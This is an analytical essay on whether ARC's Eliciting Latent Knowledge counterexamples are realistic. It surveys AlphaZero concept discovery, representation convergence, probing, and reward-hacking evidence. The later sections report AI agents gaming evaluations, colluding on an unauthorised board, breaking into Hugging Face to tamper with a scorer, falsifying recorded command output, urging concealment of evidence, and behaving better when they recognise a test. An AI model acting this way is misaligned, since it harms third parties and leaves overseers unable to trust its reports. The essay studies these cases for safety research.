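Whether a counterexample is realistic depends on what gradient descent produces, and researchers can now examine much stronger models than existed when ARC posed the problem. ARC's counterexamples rely on the claims that networks reason in concepts humans lack, that a reporter trained on easy questions repeats human mistakes on hard ones, and that training produces models that pursue the score itself. The evidence on each claim differs considerably.

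### Concepts that humans lack

Chess is a convenient place to look for machine concepts because centuries of play have left human concepts well documented. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and reached a superhuman standard. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge that machines have and humans lack.

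Researchers first recorded AlphaZero's internal activity on 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activity spanned in each layer. In two late layers, the activity spanned more directions for AlphaZero's games than for the grandmasters' games, although the board positions themselves spanned fewer. The network therefore seems to represent distinctions in its own games that human play does not require.

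To find single concepts, they used the program's search. At each position AlphaZero examines many continuations and prefers one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity in a layer t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same point in a worse one. A concept is a vector v that solves

minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the worse one, and the minimisation pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept compact. Schut and colleagues then filter the vectors twice, keeping only those that carry information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and then only those that are teachable. They test teachability by showing examples to another AI agent and checking that it improves.

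In one example, White's queen and rooks face a weakened black king. Most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and regroups on the far side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach such concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over three phases. If the phases were equally long, the first three players gained five, three and two puzzles out of 12, and the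 fourth gained one out of 16. Together they would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each comparison is with the player's own earlier score, so some of the gain could come from getting used to the puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

The result supports a mild form of the first claim, since a network trained without human examples developed useful patterns that the best human players did not already apply. But the teachability filter removes any concept that cannot be taught, so the study could not have found the kind of concept the breaker describes. The discovered concepts also tend to combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from human principles, which makes them very different from the concepts of a predictor that represents only atoms.

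ARC's breaker also needs the opposite gap, in which M lacks a human concept, such as "diamond", that H has. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be recovered accurately from the trained network's activity, though nothing in the training encouraged humanlike play. So AlphaZero, the superhuman system that researchers have examined most closely for this purpose, had many human concepts as well as its own.

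However, chess is an easy case for translation because humans and AlphaZero have the same goal and both can see the whole board. Nobody needs to look inside the network to find out whether a piece is missing.

Wentworth's natural abstractions would be more plausible if networks trained in different ways ended up with the same concepts. Many researchers have reported such a trend, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it as the claim that models with different architectures, data and objectives learn surprisingly similar representations, and that the similarity grows as the models improve. It also notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

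Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the trend comes from the way researchers measure it. Many measures compare how the activity in two networks varies together over a set of inputs. If two networks have dₓ and d_y dimensions and their activity is completely unrelated, the expected size of this interaction over n inputs is still

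dₓ × d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,000 dimensions each and 1,001 inputs, the unnormalised similarity is 1,000 when it should be zero. After the usual normalisation, the spurious similarity grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs, so larger networks look more alike just because of their size. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

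Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They repeatedly pair each input's activity in one network with a random input's activity in the other and compute the similarity, to see how high the score goes by chance. They set scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores one. If the cut-off is 0.30, for instance, a raw score of 0.40 becomes about 0.14. For the best match among many layers, they repeat the search after each shuffle, so that the correction also accounts for the searching.

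After this correction, the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still had similar neighbours. Suppose we take 1,001 pictures and find the ten others that each network represents as most similar to a given picture. Two unrelated networks would share 1 per cent of these neighbours on average. Real networks share significantly more, even when one handles images and the other text, though the distances between neighbours differ from network to network.

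This weakens a strong reading of natural abstractions, on which capable networks come to share one picture of the world, but not a weaker one. Shared neighbourhoods might help a reporter find the predictor's counterpart of "diamond" by looking at which scenes the predictor groups together. But the predictor may also group a scene containing a diamond with one containing a good photograph of a diamond, and a reporter relying on those groupings would make the same mistake as a human. The networks also learned from overlapping sources, often text that people wrote, so their agreement does not show what a learner without that influence would do. ELK's predictor forecasts the results of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models of this kind as "largely unexplored".

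Language models raise a further question, which is how much of what they represent they can put into words. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the model's final activity, and therefore the words it is likely to produce now or later. Averaged over positions in a thousand prompts, this gives a matrix for each layer:

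J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then by the matrix that turns activity into words gives a ranked list of the words the model is inclined to use. Each word corresponds to a direction, and combinations of a few of these directions make up what the researchers call the J-space.

The researchers then split the representations of concepts such as a sport or a country into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They told a model to think of an item from a category, then tried to replace its choice with another item by altering only one of the two parts. Altering the J-space part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Altering the remainder with the same total strength did so in 5 per cent, which fell to zero when they also prevented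 the altered remainder from feeding back into the J-space.

The other 93 per cent is not evidence of concepts that humans lack, because the experiment began with ordinary human concepts and most of the variance lay outside the J-space even for those. The lens can't detect an alien concept anyway, since it finds only directions tied to words in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only words the vocabulary stores as a single unit. The finding does show that much of a model's activity doesn't feed directly into what it says. Anthropic reports that a model deprived of its J-space still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. A reporter that merely asked the model would get information mainly about the small part of its activity in the J-space.

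On the first claim, present networks share many concepts with experts and have some that experts lack. They also contain much information that their written output does not readily express. This does not settle whether a network far beyond human ability in physics or engineering would keep a usable counterpart of "diamond". The chess evidence is the best available for a superhuman system, but chess is the subject where the breaker's problem is least likely to arise.

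### Copying human mistakes on hard questions

A proper test of the second claim needs questions that the researchers can answer and a weaker judge cannot. Suppose the judge supplies the training labels, but only for questions the judge gets right. The researchers then try the reporter on 1,000 harder questions, 200 of which the judge gets wrong. If the model has learned all the answers, a direct translator gets all 1,000 right and a reporter that simulates the judge gets 800 right. A score of 80 per cent could easily be mistaken for that of an honest reporter that makes mistakes on hard questions. The researchers can distinguish the translator from the simulator only on the 200 questions the judge gets wrong, because the translator gets all of them right and the simulator gets none.

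Experiments on language models have at least established a precondition for honest reporting. Burns and colleagues found in earlier work that these models encode the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen and others, took up ARC's problem directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which builds on the 2023 paper, describes that paper's finding that linear probes "could recover correct answers from activations even when model outputs were wrong". A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter. It multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results, and the total gives a yes or no answer.

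A network can evidently output one answer while its activations encode another, and a simple probe can recover the true one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the direct translator is easy to find. It is weaker evidence against the breaker than it seems, because the researchers had to know the right answers to score the probe. On questions that people can grade, the truth is the same as what a well-informed person would believe. A probe that recovers the right answer might therefore track the truth, or it might track the belief of an expert who knows more than the model's output shows. ARC's improved human simulator, which uses everything people know, would also pass this test.

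Later experiments have mostly tested a related question, whether people can extract something a model is withholding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without using it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to learn it without seeing it written. The team was able to recover the word both from the model's answers alone and with tools that read its internal activity. But the secret was a single English word, so neither the model nor the researchers needed an unfamiliar concept, and the researchers could recognise success at once. *Split Personality Training* teaches the model an additional persona that reports on the model's own internal states, whereas most other methods train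 a separate decoder to read them. It cites findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can explain them.

One of Anthropic's experiments bears on how such a reporter might work. The researchers gave a model a short passage in the past tense and told it to continue. The model wrote in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the words the lens found. When the researchers asked about the timing of the events before showing the model the same passage, "past" did appear. The model used the information both times, but only put it in a form it could report when asked about it.

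By ARC's definition, the model knows the tense in both cases. But the second case also shows that answering a question can start a computation that predicting doesn't. That computation might express what the network had already computed, or it might equally be a new inference from the text. A reporter that makes new inferences from the observations can make them the way a human would. For verb tense the difference is harmless, since the answer is right either way.

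At current scale, simple methods can often read correct answers from inside a network, even when its output is false. This does not show which reporter training would select once a model knows things that no person can check. Experiments on questions with known answers can only approximate that situation, by having a weaker judge label the answers. They then rely on an analogy between two gaps, the one between a weak judge and a strong one and the one between people and a superhuman model. The weak judge lacks facts that the researchers have, but its concepts may not differ from the model's as much as ARC's test case supposes.

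### Going after the score

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The measure is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model succeeds on in half of its attempts. METR (2026) found that the result depended on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included exploits meant to reveal the hidden tests.

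| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

The second figure is more than twenty times the first, and METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR cautions that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

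A larger case followed within weeks. In July, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which one of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised under the same title. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to run in isolation, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

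The agents' reasons matter more for ELK than the attack itself. Within four hours they had a general way to get the test answers. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject an answer if the record showed that an agent had cheated to get it. They therefore put several days of effort into making cheated answers look legitimate. Investigators who read the agents' written reasoning found that the agents' most common motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

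This is close to what ARC's breaker assumes when it follows the rule that "you get what you train for". The agents had the right answers but kept going because they were pursuing the scorer's verdict. They also reasoned about what the scorer would see and conclude. A human simulator needs the same ability to reason about a person, so it is hard for critics to object that a capable network would have no model of its evaluator.

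Some agents also departed from the breaker's model by deliberately ending their own runs, at the risk of failing, to give the other agents information about the scorer. A system that chose every output to maximise its own score would not do this, so a breaker who assumed such a system would have predicted the agents' cheating but missed their cooperation. This supports a limited version of Pope's point that a model need not want what its loss rewards. High scores clearly shaped the agents' behaviour, but their goals were not strictly tied to their own scores.

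ARC's standard counterexample doesn't need any of this, since a human simulator need not pursue a goal. But the incident makes worse cases more plausible. ARC let builders ignore most predictors that run their own optimisation process, and its SmartVault has a planner separate from the predictor. In the agents of 2026, a single trained network predicts, plans and acts. If a reporter shared its computation with a network that already reasons about its scorer, the builder would have to consider a reporter that searches for answers the evaluator will approve, as well as one that happens to agree with the evaluator.

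It is much harder to say how often training produces such a model. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts from one test during one week of July, and they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards. The transcripts came from evaluations, where scores don't necessarily change the model, although Greenblatt adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The evidence shows that the pursuit of scores is not a purely theoretical worry. But it isn't enough to estimate the probability that the realistic standard requires, and it is of little use for judging models that are better at choosing when to cheat.

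METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassuring, in a sense, because it was overt and OpenAI detected and reported it. This suggests to METR that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of observed cheating could therefore mean that models were cheating less or that they were hiding it better.

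### Judging realism in advance

ARC argued for working on unlikely cases partly because it feared that the first clear warning would come when the danger was already close. But Christiano later argued, at the end of 2022, that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory beforehand and clearly measure whether a remedy worked. He also thought those measurements should carry over to an AI that might seize power. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Christiano thought the chance that researchers could study this in the same way was above 50 per cent, assuming that it turns out to be a problem at all.

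Christiano reasoned that most plausible approaches to alignment can be tested in pieces. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can try it on models that are not yet dangerous. If a method requires that a model be unable to tell a test from real use, they can check whether the model can. Christiano advised choosing methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. A sceptic replied that networks might start representing information in a new way, so methods tuned on earlier models would stop working. Christiano answered that networks change their representations all the time, which gives researchers many chances to study such changes before any of them is fatal.

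Part of this has come true. Reward hacking appeared openly, in many forms, while people could still detect and investigate it. The sceptic had also expected that an AI would not attempt anything bad in the real world until it judged itself powerful enough to succeed. But the July agents attacked a real company to get a better test result, and were caught. One incident is weak evidence, and the sceptic was thinking of takeover attempts, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test. Still, it is the sort of early and embarrassing failure that Christiano expected.

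Some older hypothetical scenarios now have real counterparts too, including the faked camera picture in ARC's vault. Investigators found that more than 7 per cent of the July transcripts contained commands with false recorded output, because an agent had made a command appear to run one thing while it ran another. Nobody designed the agents to do this. The examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the automated scorer. But people read the same transcripts, so a method for fooling the scorer would also have given them a false picture.

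Anthropic's paper gives a partial example of a model that behaves well only because it is under test. In some evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's internal activity, though the model's output said nothing similar. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. So a model can already look better in a test than it should because it recognises the test. The experiment also supports Christiano's side, since the researchers found the effect in a model whose internals they could inspect and alter.

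Other failures on the breaker's list have not shown up in these studies. None reports a predictor whose concepts resisted every attempt at translation, although the chess study's filter would have hidden one. None describes the abrupt change that Christiano thought would be especially persuasive, in which a model behaves well until it can overpower its overseer and then does so, with no failed attempts in between. Both optimists and pessimists would predict the absence of that case so far, because it requires a model strong enough to win. No study could ever report finding tampering that leaves no trace humans can recognise. Critics who count such absences in favour of the realistic standard need to show that the failure would have been visible if it had occurred.

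Networks have also failed in ways that the breaker's rule gives no reason to expect. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, after which the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The loss rewarded only insecure code. Someone who looked only for models that do well on the loss would have predicted the insecure code but had no reason to predict the harmful answers, because a model that stayed polite everywhere else would have fitted the training data equally well.

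The survey describes a follow-up in which another team made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, misaligned through only nine very small additions to its weights. The team compared its activity with that of the original and derived a single direction from the difference. Adding that direction to the well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 50 per cent of the time, and removing it from the misaligned model stopped them. This fits Christiano's hope that a large network may have some piece that people can read, even if most of it stays opaque.

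Two other findings in the survey make small experiments a less certain guide. Misalignment of this kind grows with model size, so experiments on small models can underestimate it. Three of the six studies the survey compares also found that misalignment set in abruptly during training, so a developer who measured a model shortly before the change would have seen little sign of it. But researchers can repeat an abrupt change in a small model as often as they like, which is the kind of study Christiano had in mind.

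Expert judgement has a mixed record too. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, was one of the three investigators of the July attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists what she had got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had expected a few separate escapes rather than 1,200 agents working together. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys. She had not foreseen that they would accept their own failure in order to help their peers, or that they would put so much work into falsifying their records.

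The list covers only her mistakes, so it doesn't show how often she was right. She also made it after the incident, when she knew OpenAI's first account of it and had spent years thinking about how training could go wrong. A breaker who described these agents in 2021 would have seemed to be making one unlikely assumption after another. Cotra now thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within about six months, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one. She argues that the July agents made little effort to hide from people but could easily have done so. Her six-month forecast is the kind that has just gone wrong, and it could be wrong in either direction.

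A better test of whether anyone can judge realism would use forecasts that people wrote down before the experiment. Suppose critics had called each of ten failures unlikely and given it a 5 per cent chance. If their judgement was good and the failures were independent, the chance that three or more would occur is

1 − (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.012

or about 1 per cent. Three such failures would be strong evidence that "unlikely" means too little when these critics say it. If none occurred, that would support them only weakly, because a critic whose failures really had a 20 per cent chance each would also see none of them about one time in ten. Cotra's earlier demand that researchers guess the shortcomings of gradient descent correctly many times over comes to much the same thing, and it would take a long list of forecasts to meet it.

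ELK is an awkward fit for Christiano's advice about choosing methods, because the baseline strategy has a particular reason to fail at the wrong moment, when the model first knows something that people don't. Researchers can create that situation early by having a deliberately limited judge write the labels, then checking which reporter training selects while the researchers themselves still know the truth. They can vary the judge's ignorance, the model's size and the number of wrong labels. They cannot yet give the model concepts that no researcher has. The AlphaZero study shows how hard it is even to recognise such a concept without first making sure that someone could learn it.
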